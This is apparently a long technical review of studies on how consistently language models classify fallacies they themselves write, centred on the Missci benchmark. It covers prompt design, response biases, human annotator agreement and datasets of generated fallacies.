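If the second call asks a yes/no question, such as "Is this a False Equivalence?", a model that always answers yes will match its own label every time. Correcting for a chance level of 1/2 does not help, because a match rate of 100% still gives a score of 1.

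Ten of the twelve tests by Mancoridis and Hitzig have this form. Even when the model has written a deliberately invalid example, the second prompt asks whether the example is invalid, so "yes" is always the consistent answer. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their scores do not separate consistency from a tendency to answer yes. Kappa cannot separate them either, because when the expected answer is always yes, chance agreement equals the match rate, and kappa is 0 for any model that answers no at least once.

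*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows how large such a bias can be. In the study, 14 language models checked feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by students. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a checker that accepted everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time.

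Some models lean towards "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two named options and then in yes/no form. In English, the yes/no form increased the number of answers for the second option, now "no", by 31% to 203%. Four of the five also answered "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, where "no" means agreement. A lean towards "no" would make a model look less consistent than it is.

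A yes/no test can control for both habits by also asking about a class that the model did not name and that does not fit the premise. The score is the share of yes answers for the named class minus the share for the other class. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0. One that answers yes for 96% of the named classes and 75% of the others scores 0.21.

The nine-way choice in Missci avoids a bias towards answering "yes" because no option means "yes". The model can still choose one class too often, but the label counts would show this.

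### What a sound test needs

A repeat of the Missci test with a current model would need five additions:

1. Label counts. A nine-by-nine table of the class from the generation call against the class from the classification call contains everything needed for the match rate, kappa and partial credit. It also shows which classes the model confuses.
2. Repeated runs. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three, with caching off so that the provider cannot return a stored answer. They use a temperature of zero, but Miller's argument favours the temperature at which people will use the model. Both calls need repeating, and every generated premise should go through the classification call several times.
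3. Shuffled class order. If both prompts list the classes in the same order, a preference for the first one produces matches. Repeated runs would not expose this. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested and also the one most swayed by the order of the answers. Stronger models are not immune: in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of two answers was reversed.
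4. Gold premises as a control. The model should classify them with the same prompt, mixed in with its own premises. If its labels are stable on gold premises and unstable on its own, its sentences are probably unclear. If they are stable on both but differ from the labels in the generation call, the trouble lies in how the model labels while writing.
5. Arguments without a fallacy, and "none" as a tenth option. Glockner and colleagues point out that accurate claims are hard to add fairly, because they tend to differ from the false ones in topic and detail. A cheaper control would put an accurate sentence from the same study in the place of the fallacious premise and ask for its class. A model that still finds a fallacy there is answering the prompt's assumption that there must be one.

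## How definitions, logical forms and examples in the prompt change agreement

Llama 2's match rate ranged from 19% to 55%, depending mainly on how the prompt described the nine fallacy classes. Glockner and colleagues concluded that logical forms seem to make both models slightly more consistent, though the results support only a narrow version of that claim. They suggested that the forms may help a model write premises in the expected shape.

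### One fallacy described three ways

For False Equivalence, the prompt could include any of the following:

- Definition: the argument "assumes that two subjects that share a single trait are equivalent".
- Logical form: X and Y both have characteristic A, so X and Y are the same or behave the same.
- Example: cats and jaguars are both felines, so there is little difference between keeping one or the other as a pet.

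The logical form works as a template for writing. Replacing X with the virus's spike protein, Y with the vaccine's spike protein and A with "being a spike protein" gives almost the premise that the annotators wrote. The definition describes the same mistake but gives no sentence to fill in, and the example gives a complete sentence about an unrelated subject.

Some of the other forms are less useful as templates. The Ambiguity form only states that someone concludes Y from an ambiguous understanding of X. The Fallacy of Exclusion form describes two people with opposing evidence, one of whom presents only the evidence on their own side. This describes someone's conduct and gives little help in wording a premise. If logical forms help a model write recognisable premises, they should help more with False Equivalence than with Exclusion, which is the most common class in the data.

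### The Llama 2 conditions, pair by pair

The six Llama 2 conditions allow nine comparisons in which one kind of information is added or swapped. The table gives the change in percentage points, with D for definitions, L for logical forms and E for examples.

| Change to the prompt | Match rate | Accuracy on gold premises |
|---|---|---|
| Logical forms replace definitions (D to L) | +14.0 | +2.4 |
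| The same, with examples present (DE to LE) | +8.3 | +0.8 |
| Logical forms added to definitions (D to DL) | +0.5 | +5.3 |
| Logical forms added to definitions and examples (DE to DLE) | −15.4 | −6.9 |
| Definitions added to logical forms (L to DL) | −13.5 | +2.9 |
| Definitions added to logical forms and examples (LE to DLE) | −23.7 | −7.7 |
| Examples added to definitions (D to DE) | −5.8 | +6.0 |
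| Examples added to logical forms (L to LE) | −11.5 | +4.4 |
| Examples added to both (DL to DLE) | −21.7 | −6.2 |

Logical forms raised the match rate when they replaced definitions, but made no difference or lowered it considerably when added to them. If the forms themselves made Llama 2 more consistent, DL should have done clearly better than D, but the two differ by half a point. For GPT-4, only D and L can be compared, and they differ by a single premise.

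Adding examples always lowered the match rate, as did adding definitions to a prompt that already had logical forms. Only the drop from D to DE is small enough to be sampling error. Prompts with one kind of information averaged 47.5%, those with two kinds averaged 39.6%, and the one with all three had a match rate of 19.3%. The length of the prompt may therefore matter more than its content. Llama 2, a 2023 model, had limited ability to use long inputs. The study had no condition that added irrelevant text of the same length to test this.

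The three comparisons that involve LE are also harder to interpret because LE used a reworded task instruction. As printed in the appendix, that instruction omits the sentence telling the model to consider only fallacies from the list. Without it, a model may name a class outside the nine, which can never match the later answer. This change could explain some of the 11.5-point drop from L to LE. The match rate also fell from D to DE and from DL to DLE, where the instruction stayed the same.

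Glockner and colleagues ran a prompt with only the class names on gold premises but not in the consistency test, so its effect on the match rate is also unknown. Compared with that prompt, logical forms may have raised Llama 2's consistency, or definitions may have lowered it.

### Better classification without better agreement

On gold premises, more information in the prompt usually helped. Given only the class names, Llama 2 chose the annotators' class for 49.3% of the premises, less than in any of the six conditions that described the classes. Both models did best with logical forms and examples, though GPT-4 did only slightly better than with logical forms alone, and that difference could be due to chance.

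Examples had opposite effects on the two measures in two of the three comparisons. Adding examples to definitions raised accuracy on gold premises by 6 points and lowered the match rate by 5.8. Adding them to logical forms raised accuracy by 4.4 points and lowered the match rate by 11.5. Someone choosing a prompt for Llama 2 by its accuracy on human-written premises would have picked LE, although the model was less consistent with LE than with L.

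This may be partly because the annotators had the same logical forms and examples to guide them. The model's own premises need not follow those forms and examples as closely, so including them in the prompt helps less when classifying these premises.

With definitions, logical forms and examples all in the prompt, Llama 2's match rate was 19.3%, less than half the 40.5% it reached with definitions alone. This is the most puzzling condition because neither call became much less accurate. Llama 2 classified 56.8% of the gold premises correctly, almost the same as with definitions alone, and in the generation call it named an accepted class for 20.9% of the gaps, against 22.3% with definitions. Two sets of labels can each stay about as accurate as before and still agree far less often, particularly when most of the labels in one set are wrong. A change in the model's most frequent label in one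 of the calls could produce this, but checking would require the label counts.

### Writing or classifying

Because both calls always contained the same kinds of information about the fallacies, no difference between conditions can be traced to one of the calls. Llama 2's 14-point gain from logical forms has at least three possible explanations:

- Logical forms helped in the generation call, so that the premise was clearer or its first label fitted better.
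- They helped in the classification call, so that the model read the same kind of premise more reliably.
- They helped because both calls contained them. A model that copies the wording of a form into its premise can find the class again by comparing the wording, with little grasp of the error.

A crossed design would separate these explanations. The model writes one set of premises with definitions in the prompt and another with logical forms. It then classifies each set twice, once with definitions and once with logical forms. Missci has only the two combinations in which the model writes and classifies with the same kind of prompt. The table's figures for the two mixed combinations are invented to show what the results might look like under each explanation.

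| Generation call | Classification call | Writing matters | Classifying matters | Shared wording matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Definitions | 40.5% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Definitions | Logical forms | 40.5% | 54.5% | 30% |
| Logical forms | Definitions | 54.5% | 40.5% | 30% |
| Logical forms | Logical forms | 54.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

If C(g, c) is the match rate with information g in the generation call and c in the classification call, the effect of logical forms on writing is the average of C(L, D) − C(D, D) and C(L, L) − C(D, L). The effect on classifying is the average of C(D, L) − C(D, D) and C(L, L) − C(L, D). The advantage of using the same information in both calls is

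C(D, D) + C(L, L) − C(D, L) − C(L, D).

This is zero in the "writing" and "classifying" columns and 35 points in the last one. Real results would probably mix all three.

The crossed design can also help separate how logical forms affect the sentence written in the generation call from how they affect the label given in that call. Two classification calls label each premise, one using definitions and the other using logical forms. If these two labels match more often for premises written with logical forms than for premises written with definitions, the sentences written with logical forms are probably clearer. If they match equally often, but agree with the label from the generation call more often for premises written with logical forms, then logical forms mainly helped the model name what it had written.

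One run of the experiment would need only 1,452 generation calls and 5,808 classification calls to cover the 363 gaps with four kinds of prompt (names only, definitions, logical forms and examples). The task instruction should stay the same throughout, and a fifth kind of prompt with irrelevant text could test the effect of prompt length.

### Definitions and logical forms in other studies

Several other studies varied what the prompt tells a model about fallacies. They measured whether the model's answers agree with human labels, or whether it notices a fallacy in conversation. None measured consistency between writing a fallacy and classifying it, but they show how easily the prompt can change the label a model gives. The newest models they tested are from 2025.

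Adding definitions to the prompt does little to help models recognise fallacies. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models*, built a dataset of 232 fallacy types and found that giving models the definitions did not appear to improve their performance. Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, tested definitions as a baseline on five datasets. GPT-4's accuracy stayed the same on three of them, rose by 2 points on news propaganda and rose by 7 points on COVID-19 claims. The 7-point gain probably came from a single item, because the single-run accuracies on that dataset are all multiples of 1/14, which suggests it has only 14 test items.

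*Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) gives the fullest comparison. It tested six models on LOGIC, a dataset of short arguments from educational websites. The models had to assign each of 299 test arguments to one of 13 classes. The table gives their accuracy in percent with six kinds of prompt. "Patterns" are templates that a language model extracted from labelled arguments. The prompts in the last two columns also include one labelled example per class, chosen either at random or for its similarity to the argument being classified.

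| Model | Names only | Definitions | Logical forms | Patterns | Random examples | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.7 | 62.1 | 63.2 | 72.2 | 63.6 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4o | 62.7 | 65.0 | 65.4 | 73.2 | 64.1 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.7 | 62.2 | 63.1 | 70.5 | 58.5 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 57.8 | 57.5 | 57.8 | 63.5 | 56.2 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.8 | 59.1 | 60.2 | 64.5 | 56.1 | 65.5 |
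| Gemma 3 27B | 60.5 | 63.5 | 62.8 | 68.5 | 60.0 | 68.5 |

Adding definitions to the prompt improved accuracy by 1.4 points on average, and adding standard logical forms improved it by 1.9. Llama 2 gained 8 to 11 points from them on Missci's gold premises. The gains may be smaller here because these newer models had already learned the textbook definitions in training, or because the class names in LOGIC are clearer than Missci's "Fallacy of Exclusion".

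More formal definitions have mixed effects. *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared everyday definitions with partly symbolic ones on a dataset of 200 texts and 23 fallacy types. With the partly symbolic definitions, GPT-4's F1 score, averaged over the classes, rose from 48.4 to 49.8, but GPT-3.5's fell from 31.3 to 27.1. Both models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

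Pan and colleagues also had models write their own definitions before classifying. Averaged over seven datasets and seven models, these definitions ranked slightly below human-written ones and slightly above using none. GPT-4's definition of Hasty Generalization covered any conclusion from "insufficient or biased evidence", which was broad enough to fit many other fallacies, and GPT-4 overused the label. The phrase also covers Missci's Biased Sample class, which GPT-4 often confused with Hasty Generalization in that dataset. A model that used its own broad definition for both generating and classifying might become more consistent but less accurate, though nobody appears to have tested this.

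### Examples and extracted patterns

Random examples made little difference to accuracy on LOGIC, though they lowered DeepSeek-R1's by 4 points. Similar examples helped every model, by 8 to 10 points. The examples in Missci are fixed textbook cases about seat belts and jaguars, so they are more like the random examples than the similar ones. Pan and colleagues also had uneven results with GPT-4. One random example per class raised its F1 score on LOGIC from 48.5 to 54.5 but lowered it on news propaganda from 34.8 to 33.2.

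The extracted patterns did about as well as similar examples. To make the patterns, Papadopulos and colleagues had Llama 3.3 explain why each training argument contains its labelled fallacy. They then had o4-mini turn the arguments and explanations into templates that keep the phrases that signal the fallacy and replace the subject matter with placeholders. One pattern for a red herring, an irrelevant distraction, is "You asked about X, but I will tell you about Y." Most classes have three to six patterns, while the standard approach gives each class a single logical form.

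Some of this advantage is specific to the dataset. LOGIC's Hasty Generalization class also includes slippery slopes, which a standard logical form for hasty generalisation does not describe. Patterns extracted from the labelled data can capture such conventions. On Reddit comments, o4-mini reached 84.7% with either the LOGIC patterns or ordinary logical forms. On US presidential debates, the result was 65.5% with the LOGIC patterns, 70.7% with logical forms and 74.1% with patterns extracted from the debates themselves.

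One of their experiments comes close to a consistency test. Models wrote the logical form of an argument, matched it to a pattern and named the fallacy, all in one answer. They often chose patterns that did not fit the form they had just written. For the argument that people now vote only with their emotions and not their brains, o4-mini wrote a form about everyone in a group doing one thing instead of another. It then chose a pattern about generalising from a small sample, although the form included no sample. Its final label, Hasty Generalization, agreed with the dataset, so the answer counts as correct in an accuracy score despite the mismatch between its steps.

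Worked explanations can also seem more useful than they are. In *The Facts Speak for Themselves*, Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz (2025) tested three GPT models on 86 short arguments, half from a textbook and half close variants of those. An answer counted as correct only if both the class and the reasoning were right. Adding an example with the textbook's explanation raised accuracy from 30% to 60% for GPT-3.5, from 49% to 63% for GPT-4 and from 13% to 86% for GPT-4o. By their description, the example came from the same class as the argument under test, so a model could get the class right by repeating the example's label.

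### Rules, steps and guiding questions

The classes in that experiment come from pragma-dialectics, a theory that treats a fallacy as a violation of one of ten rules for resolving a disagreement through discussion. A personal attack, for example, violates the Freedom Rule because it tries to stop the other side from making its case. When Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz added the ten rules and their definitions to the prompt without an example, accuracy fell from 30% to 12% for GPT-3.5 and from 49% to 42% for GPT-4, but rose from 13% to 39% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o may have done badly without the rules because it had to recall their names. The results varied too much across the three models to show whether theory helps in general.

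Breaking definitions into small steps also helped some models but not others. In *Follow My Lead*, Wang, Bansal and colleagues (2025) rewrote each of 232 fallacy descriptions as a series of yes/no questions and tested three models on one statement per fallacy. With the original descriptions and logical forms, all three scored between 42% and 44%. The yes/no questions raised Claude Sonnet 4's score to 55.2% but lowered GPT-4o's to 36.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to 39.2%.

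Wang and colleagues then added a graph of fallacies that models tend to confuse, and told the models to check the neighbours of their first choice before deciding. All three improved, to 62.9%, 47.8% and 52.2% respectively. The researchers had built the graph from the models' errors on the same 232 statements, so the gain on new statements could be smaller. The idea would still suit Missci, where a prompt could tell the model to consider False Equivalence whenever it is about to answer Ambiguity. If both calls included such a check, they might also agree more often.

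Pan and colleagues tested five prompting schemes in which the model works in several steps before it names a class. They reported average gains of 1.6 points for GPT-4 and 7.5 points for the small Llama 3. These gains are somewhat inflated because they compare the best of the five schemes with the better of two simple prompts, selected on the test data. In three of the schemes, the model analysed the argument before it saw the list of classes. With these schemes, models answered outside the list or found no fallacy in 12% to 15% of cases, compared with 4% to 5% with the simple prompts. In a consistency test, such answers would count as mismatches.

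Jeong and colleagues had a model produce a counterargument, an explanation and a statement of the argument's goal, and turn each into a question about the argument. The final prompt included all three questions, ranked by how confident the model was in the class it chose when using each one. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 40% to 49% on LOGIC, from 60% to 84% on a set of short dialogues, and from 18% to 78% on climate claims. Performance fell when the researchers replaced words in the questions with loosely related ones, so the gain did not come only from adding text to the prompt.

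The questions could also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. GPT-4 correctly classified a remark about lending money to someone who looks unemployed as a personal attack, but changed its answer to faulty generalisation when any of the three questions was added to the prompt. One question asked about stereotypes based on appearance, which makes the new answer understandable. If one call in a consistency test included such a question and the other did not, the resulting mismatch would reflect the prompts more than the model's grasp of the classes.

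### Fallacies in conversation

A classification prompt states that there is a fallacy to find, which people rarely do in ordinary conversation. *Beyond Detection* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese benchmark of about 50,000 scenarios in which one person uses a fallacy on another. The model replies as the target of the fallacy. An interviewer, presented as a close friend, then asks what the model would do and why. GPT-4-Turbo judges whether the answers show any awareness of the flawed reasoning, and its verdicts agreed well with human ones (a kappa of 0.83).

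The five models had an average F1 score of 66.6% when they classified the fallacies in isolation, but showed awareness of them in only 34.2% of the conversations. DeepSeek-R1 did best at both, with 78.5% and 52.7%. GPT-4-Turbo had nearly the same classification score, 74.6%, but an awareness rate of only 27.1%. The two measures use different scales, so the size of the gap has no exact meaning. A model may also detect a fallacy without mentioning it, because a polite reply seems to suit the role better. Niu and colleagues added the interview to make this less likely, but it remains possible.

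Their results suggest that the personality assigned in the prompt matters a great deal. When the prompt described GPT-4-Turbo's character as critical, its awareness rate rose from 27.1% to 59.6%. It fell to 8.9% for a submissive character and to 4.8% for an insecure one. None of these descriptions contained information about fallacies.

The two Missci calls also give the model different roles, since it has to make a false claim look well supported when generating and find what is wrong with the argument when classifying. This change of role could cause some of the mismatches, however the prompt describes the nine classes. A simple test would be to ask for the label in a separate call that tells the model it has to defend its sentence, and compare the result with the usual classification call.

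## What human judges say about the model's premises and labels

When a model gives the same premise two different labels, the match rate does not show which label is wrong, and both may be right. Someone has to read the premise to find out, and people often disagree about fallacies too.

### How far people agree

The Missci annotators' score of 0.52 on Krippendorff's alpha comes from comparing two rates of disagreement:

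α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Dₒ is how often two annotators gave the same gap different classes. Dₑ is how often they would have done so if all the labels were shuffled at random. An alpha of 0.52 therefore means the annotators disagreed 48% as often as they would have by chance. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha also works when some items have two annotators and others three, as in Missci.

The figure covers the 253 gaps that at least two annotators found. The annotators also differed over which gaps an argument had. In the 70 arguments that all three reconstructed, each annotator found on average 72.5% of the gaps on the final list.

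Agreement at this level is normal for fallacies. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that merges earlier fallacy collections, reviews the agreement in several of them. Alpha ranged from 0.46 to 0.60 for political debates. For Reddit comments, kappa averaged 0.515 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.64 depending on the fallacy, although annotators looked for only one type at a time. Kappa reached 0.79 in a study whose annotators only had to spot personal attacks.

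In Missci, interchangeable fallacies explain some of the disagreement. The dataset has 115 more fallacies than gaps, so at most about a quarter of the gaps have more than one accepted class. Glockner and colleagues limited the alternatives with a rule that the more specific class takes precedence. For example, a conclusion drawn from a biased sample could count as Causal Oversimplification, since it assumes that the bias did not affect the outcome, but under the rule it is a Biased Sample Fallacy. Neither of the prompts to the models contains this rule, so a model could reasonably name the broader class one time and the narrower one the next.

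Most fallacy datasets settle disagreements between annotators by discussion or majority vote. MAFALDA instead gives each fallacious passage a set of labels and accepts any of them. One of its examples is the argument that a candidate who won the last New Hampshire primary will also win the next. A reader who thinks the two elections are unrelated will call this a false cause. Another may think the earlier win helps the candidate but is only one factor, which makes the argument a causal oversimplification. The set can also include "no fallacy", in which case a model is not penalised for leaving the passage unlabelled. If a passage contains two separate fallacies and an answer has to name both, MAFALDA lists the passage twice.

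With such sets, a researcher could mark each of a model's two answers separately. If a model wrote the primary argument, labelled it a false cause and later classified it as a causal oversimplification, both answers would be correct even though they don't match.

### When one person writes a fallacy and another names it

In two projects, people wrote fallacies of an assigned type for others to identify, which is the closest human counterpart to the model test. The older project is *Argotario* (Habernal, Hannemann and colleagues, 2017), an online game designed to collect fallacious arguments. Players receive a topic and a fallacy type, such as a personal attack or a red herring, and try to write an argument that hides the flaw. Other players then guess the type. The game counts the writer's assigned type as only one vote and estimates the final label only after four guesses.

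Habernal, Pauli and Gurevych (2018), in *Adapting Serious Game for Fallacious Argumentation to German*, relabelled 296 arguments by hand and found that 229 of them (77%) had the fallacy type the player was asked to write. Players did best on appeals to an irrelevant authority, with an F1 score of 95%, and worst on red herrings, with about 60%. Their votes on the arguments' types were more reliable, matching the researchers' labels for 90 of the 92 arguments with at least three votes. The two exceptions were ironic replies that alluded to German history, and the three voters had all chosen different labels.

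So most of the errors in this game came from the writing. But the readers had two advantages over a model in the classification call. Their label combined several opinions, and the designers had chosen fallacy types that are easy to tell apart. Assuming five or six equally common types, the writers' 77% is about 0.72 when corrected for chance. The estimate for GPT-4's match rate with definitions was 0.56, but it had nine closely related classes to choose from.

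The second project used longer texts and found much lower agreement. Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024), in *CoCoLoFa*, had 143 crowd workers write comments on news articles, assigning each comment one of eight fallacy types or none. GPT-4 offered suggestions, but the workers had to type the comments themselves and followed a suggestion completely in only 3% of them. Two experts with doctorates in linguistics then labelled 237 comments. Their kappa with the assigned labels averaged 0.57 for one expert and 0.46 for the other. Their kappa with each other was 0.47, so they agreed with the writers about as well as with each other. With only one expert, many mismatches would have looked like the writer's mistake, even though a second expert might have agreed with the writer.

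Most of the disagreements between the experts were about whether a comment contained a fallacy at all. The Missci classification prompt excludes that question, which should make agreement easier. Agreement also varied by fallacy type. Kappas with the assigned label were 0.83 and 0.69 for appeals to the majority, but 0.27 and 0.24 for false dilemmas. The experts' agreement with each other on hasty generalisation was only 0.21, yet this was the most clear-cut class in Missci, where the fact-checkers had usually pointed out the small sample. How easily people recognise a fallacy evidently depends on the information in the text as well as on the definition.

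Neither project asked the writers to label their own texts again later, so there is still no human match rate to compare with GPT-4's.

### The manual check of 240 outputs

Glockner and colleagues read 60 outputs of the generation call from each of four conditions, with each of the two models prompted with either definitions or logical forms. In half of each 60, the model had named a class that the annotators accepted for the gap, and in the other half it had named a different class. The researchers did not know which model or prompt had produced each output.

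The judges first decided whether the premise was plausible, meaning that it would close the gap in the argument. If it was, they decided whether it contained the fallacy the model had named. The table gives the counts out of 30.

| Condition | Accepted class: plausible premise | Accepted class: plausible and label fits | Other class: plausible premise | Other class: plausible and label fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
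| GPT-4, logical forms | 26 | 26 | 25 | 11 |
| GPT-4, definitions | 25 | 24 | 18 | 10 |
| Llama 2, logical forms | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 2, definitions | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

With logical forms, GPT-4 wrote a plausible premise about as often when it named an unaccepted class as when it named an accepted one. But of the 25 plausible premises with an unaccepted class, 14 had the wrong label, meaning that GPT-4 had found a flaw that would support the claim but misnamed it. With definitions, this happened in 8 of 18 cases.

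A mismatch can therefore be a correction. For example, if GPT-4 writes a clear False Equivalence, labels it a Hasty Generalization and later classifies it correctly, the correct classification counts as a mismatch and lowers the match rate.

The counts also show that GPT-4's accuracy score in the generation call was too low. In 11 cases with logical forms and 10 with definitions, GPT-4 wrote a plausible premise and labelled its flaw correctly, but the annotators had not listed that fallacy class for the gap.

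Implausible premises can look convincing at first. One claim in the dataset is that the world needs climate change because stopping COVID-19 requires higher temperatures. For it, one model wrote the premise that efforts to combat climate change would make the world warmer and so spread the virus. The premise uses words that fit the topic but doesn't support the claim.

Glockner and colleagues do not report how much raters agreed in this check. Trained annotators often disagreed about the class, so other readers might have accepted some of the labels these researchers rejected.

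### Recalculating the overall estimates

Outputs with an accepted class made up half of each sample but only 19% to 32% of all outputs. To estimate the rate for a whole condition, Glockner and colleagues therefore weight the two halves:

s = A × h₁ + (1 − A) × h₂.

The weighted rate is A × h₁ + (1 − A) × h₂, where A is the share of gaps for which the model named an accepted class, and h₁ and h₂ are the rates in the accepted and unaccepted halves. For plausible premises by GPT-4 with logical forms, this is 0.292 × 26/30 + 0.708 × 25/30 = 0.843, compared with the published figure of 0.867.

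Only the published estimates for GPT-4 with definitions can be reproduced from the counts. In the other three conditions, the published share of plausible premises equals the rate in the accepted half alone (26/30, 5/30 and 7/30), so the weighting was probably left out. The error matters most for Llama 2. With the weighting applied, its share of plausible premises falls from 16.7% to 8.6% with logical forms and from 23.3% to 15.6% with definitions. The published estimates for fitting labels are off by about one to two points. The table below gives estimates calculated from the counts with the formula.

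| Condition | Plausible premise, label fits | Plausible premise, label wrong | Premise not plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, logical forms | 51% | 33% | 16% |
| GPT-4, definitions | 48% | 19% | 33% |
| Llama 2, logical forms | 6% | 3% | 91% |
| Llama 2, definitions | 13% | 3% | 84% |

Each half has only 30 outputs, so the margin of error is wide. For the share of GPT-4's labels that fit, it is about 12 or 13 percentage points either way.

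### How many matches could be the same mistake twice

With logical forms, GPT-4's two labels matched for 61% of its premises, but only about 51% of its premises were plausible and had a fitting label. At least about 10 points of the match rate therefore came from premises that were implausible or had a label that didn't fit. With definitions, the minimum was 13 points.

These extra matches do not prove that GPT-4 ever gave a plausible premise the same wrong label twice. The excess is about as large as the margin of error, and it could all come from implausible premises, whose labels nobody scored. Those labels could be correct, because a sentence can fail to support the claim and still be a clear example of the fallacy GPT-4 named.

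About 33% of GPT-4's premises with logical forms were plausible but had the wrong label. If GPT-4 repeated all of those labels when classifying the premises, more than half of the matches would be repeated errors. If it corrected them all, the corrections would account for 33 of the 39 percentage points of mismatch. With definitions, the share is 19%, so corrections could explain at most half of the mismatches. Comparing the human verdicts with the classification labels for the same 60 outputs would narrow this range considerably, but the published results report the two separately.

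The evidence is much clearer for Llama 2, which was most consistent with logical forms, at 54.5%, although only about 9% of its premises in that condition were plausible. At least 45 points of that match rate must therefore come from cases where Llama 2 gave the same label twice to a premise that did not fill the gap in the argument. Sampling error cannot explain a difference that large.

The human judgments also weaken the idea that logical forms made Llama 2 more consistent by improving its premises. Judges found 7 of its 60 outputs plausible with logical forms and 11 of 60 with definitions. GPT-4 wrote 51 plausible premises with logical forms and 43 with definitions, but its labels fitted a smaller share of them with logical forms (37 of 51, against 34 of 43).

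### Naming the class with and without writing the premise

A model that writes the premise first can use it when choosing a label. This seems to help GPT-4, which gained 5 points with definitions and about the same with logical forms (from 24.5% to 29.2%). Each gain is 17 or 18 of the 363 gaps and could be chance on its own, although both are in the same direction. Llama 2 lost 2.5 points with definitions and more in the other five conditions.

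The manual check suggests that the quality of the premise is the deciding factor. Glockner and colleagues also recorded whether each premise expressed the same flaw as the annotators' own premise. The counts below follow from the percentages they report for GPT-4's 120 outputs.

| Prompt and premise | Outputs | Accepted class, writing the premise | Accepted class, without writing it |
|---|---|---|---|
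| Definitions, same flaw as annotators | 25 | 22 | 16 |
| Definitions, different flaw | 35 | 8 | 4 |
| Logical forms, same flaw as annotators | 30 | 26 | 16 |
| Logical forms, different flaw | 30 | 4 | 4 |

With logical forms, the whole gain came from outputs in which GPT-4 had found the same flaw as the annotators. The table overstates the benefit of writing the premise, because the researchers chose half of the outputs for having an accepted label after GPT-4 wrote the premise. The gaps with good premises were also easier to begin with, as the last column shows.

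GPT-4 did much better on the harder gaps when it was given the annotators' gold premise. Where its own premise had expressed a different flaw, it classified the gold premise correctly in 69% of cases with definitions and 72% with logical forms. This is a reason to trust the label from the classification call over the label from the generation call, though GPT-4's own sentences are often less clear than the annotators'.

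### Do models write the fallacy they are asked for?

In Missci, the model chooses the fallacy class. Researchers who need training or test data usually specify the class in advance, so the question is whether the text contains the requested fallacy. Early datasets of this kind were simple. Helwe and colleagues describe Hong and colleagues' 2023 dataset, which GPT-4 wrote, as toy examples.

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Socrates or Smartypants*, compared three ways of getting Claude 3.7, an early-2025 model, to write fallacies. In the direct method, Claude received a definition and examples and wrote new sentences. In the second, it first had to express the fallacy as a small program in Prolog, a logic programming language. In the third, called SmartyPat, the researchers wrote the logical rules themselves. For example, the rule for the Fallacy of Composition requires a part that has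 some property and a whole that lacks it, such as a chimney that survives a fire when the building does not. Claude supplied facts of this form, the program kept only the combinations that satisfied the rule, and Claude turned them into sentences.

Each method produced 20 sentences for each of 11 fallacy types. GPT-4o scored every sentence three times, from 0 to 3, on how well it fitted the intended type. The averages by type ranged from 1.78 to 2.60 for the direct method and from 2.83 to 3.00 for SmartyPat. For the Fallacy of Composition, all 60 of SmartyPat's scores were 3, compared with 9 of 60 for the direct method. Xu and colleagues left three types out of the comparison, including false dilemma and equivocation, because Claude already handled them almost perfectly with the direct method. They argue that such fallacies depend on surface features of the wording, which language models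 imitate easily.

The scores depend heavily on GPT-4o's judgement. People also labelled the SmartyPat sentences and agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.77), but Xu and colleagues do not report how often the labels matched the intended type. Contextomy gives particular reason to doubt the scores. It means taking a quotation out of context, as in an argument that time must pass more slowly in poor countries because "time is money". GPT-4o gave SmartyPat's contextomy sentences an average of 2.92 out of 3, but named contextomy for only 5% of them when it had to identify their fallacies from a list of 14 types. Either GPT-4o scored the sentences too highly when it was given the intended type, or it failed to recognise the type unaided.

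Claude also named contextomy for only 5% of these sentences. Across all 11 types, it named the intended fallacy for 79%. This comes close to a consistency test, since the same model had worded the sentences. But the test was easier than Missci's because the researchers' rules had ensured the logical structure and Claude could list several fallacies per sentence.

*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used a consistency test in building LoFa, a set of 19,492 fallacious arguments for wrong answers to factual questions. DeepSeek-R1, another early-2025 model, wrote each argument using a fallacy type assigned from a list of ten. In a separate prompt, the same model then had to pick the type from the list that best fit the argument. If its choice differed from the assigned type, the system generated a new argument and repeated the test.

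Shen and colleagues report that the checker agreed with a panel of five experts more than 95% of the time. This agreement rate measures the checker's reliability, but gives little information about how often the first draft had the right fallacy. Under their guidelines, the experts had to confirm or reject the intended type, which is easier than choosing one of ten.

Some arguments in LoFa also name their own fallacy. A circular argument about the Earth's crust contains the sentence "This circular logic is flawless", and an appeal to authority begins with a statement that it will use that fallacy. A model could label these correctly from those words alone. Any write-then-classify test has to remove such clues before the model classifies the argument, or the match rate will be too high.

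Producing one particular flaw and no other takes more skill than writing a bad argument. In a side experiment, Shen and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 to argue for wrong answers, without requesting any fallacy. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged only 25% of DeepSeek-V3's arguments and 9% of GPT-4's to be logically sound.

Shen and colleagues do not report what share of first drafts passed LoFa's check. That share would be a match rate for DeepSeek-R1 with ten fallacy types, based on thousands of arguments. The finished dataset contains all but 28 of the 19,520 possible arguments, so nearly every request eventually produced an argument that passed, but it is unclear how many attempts this took.

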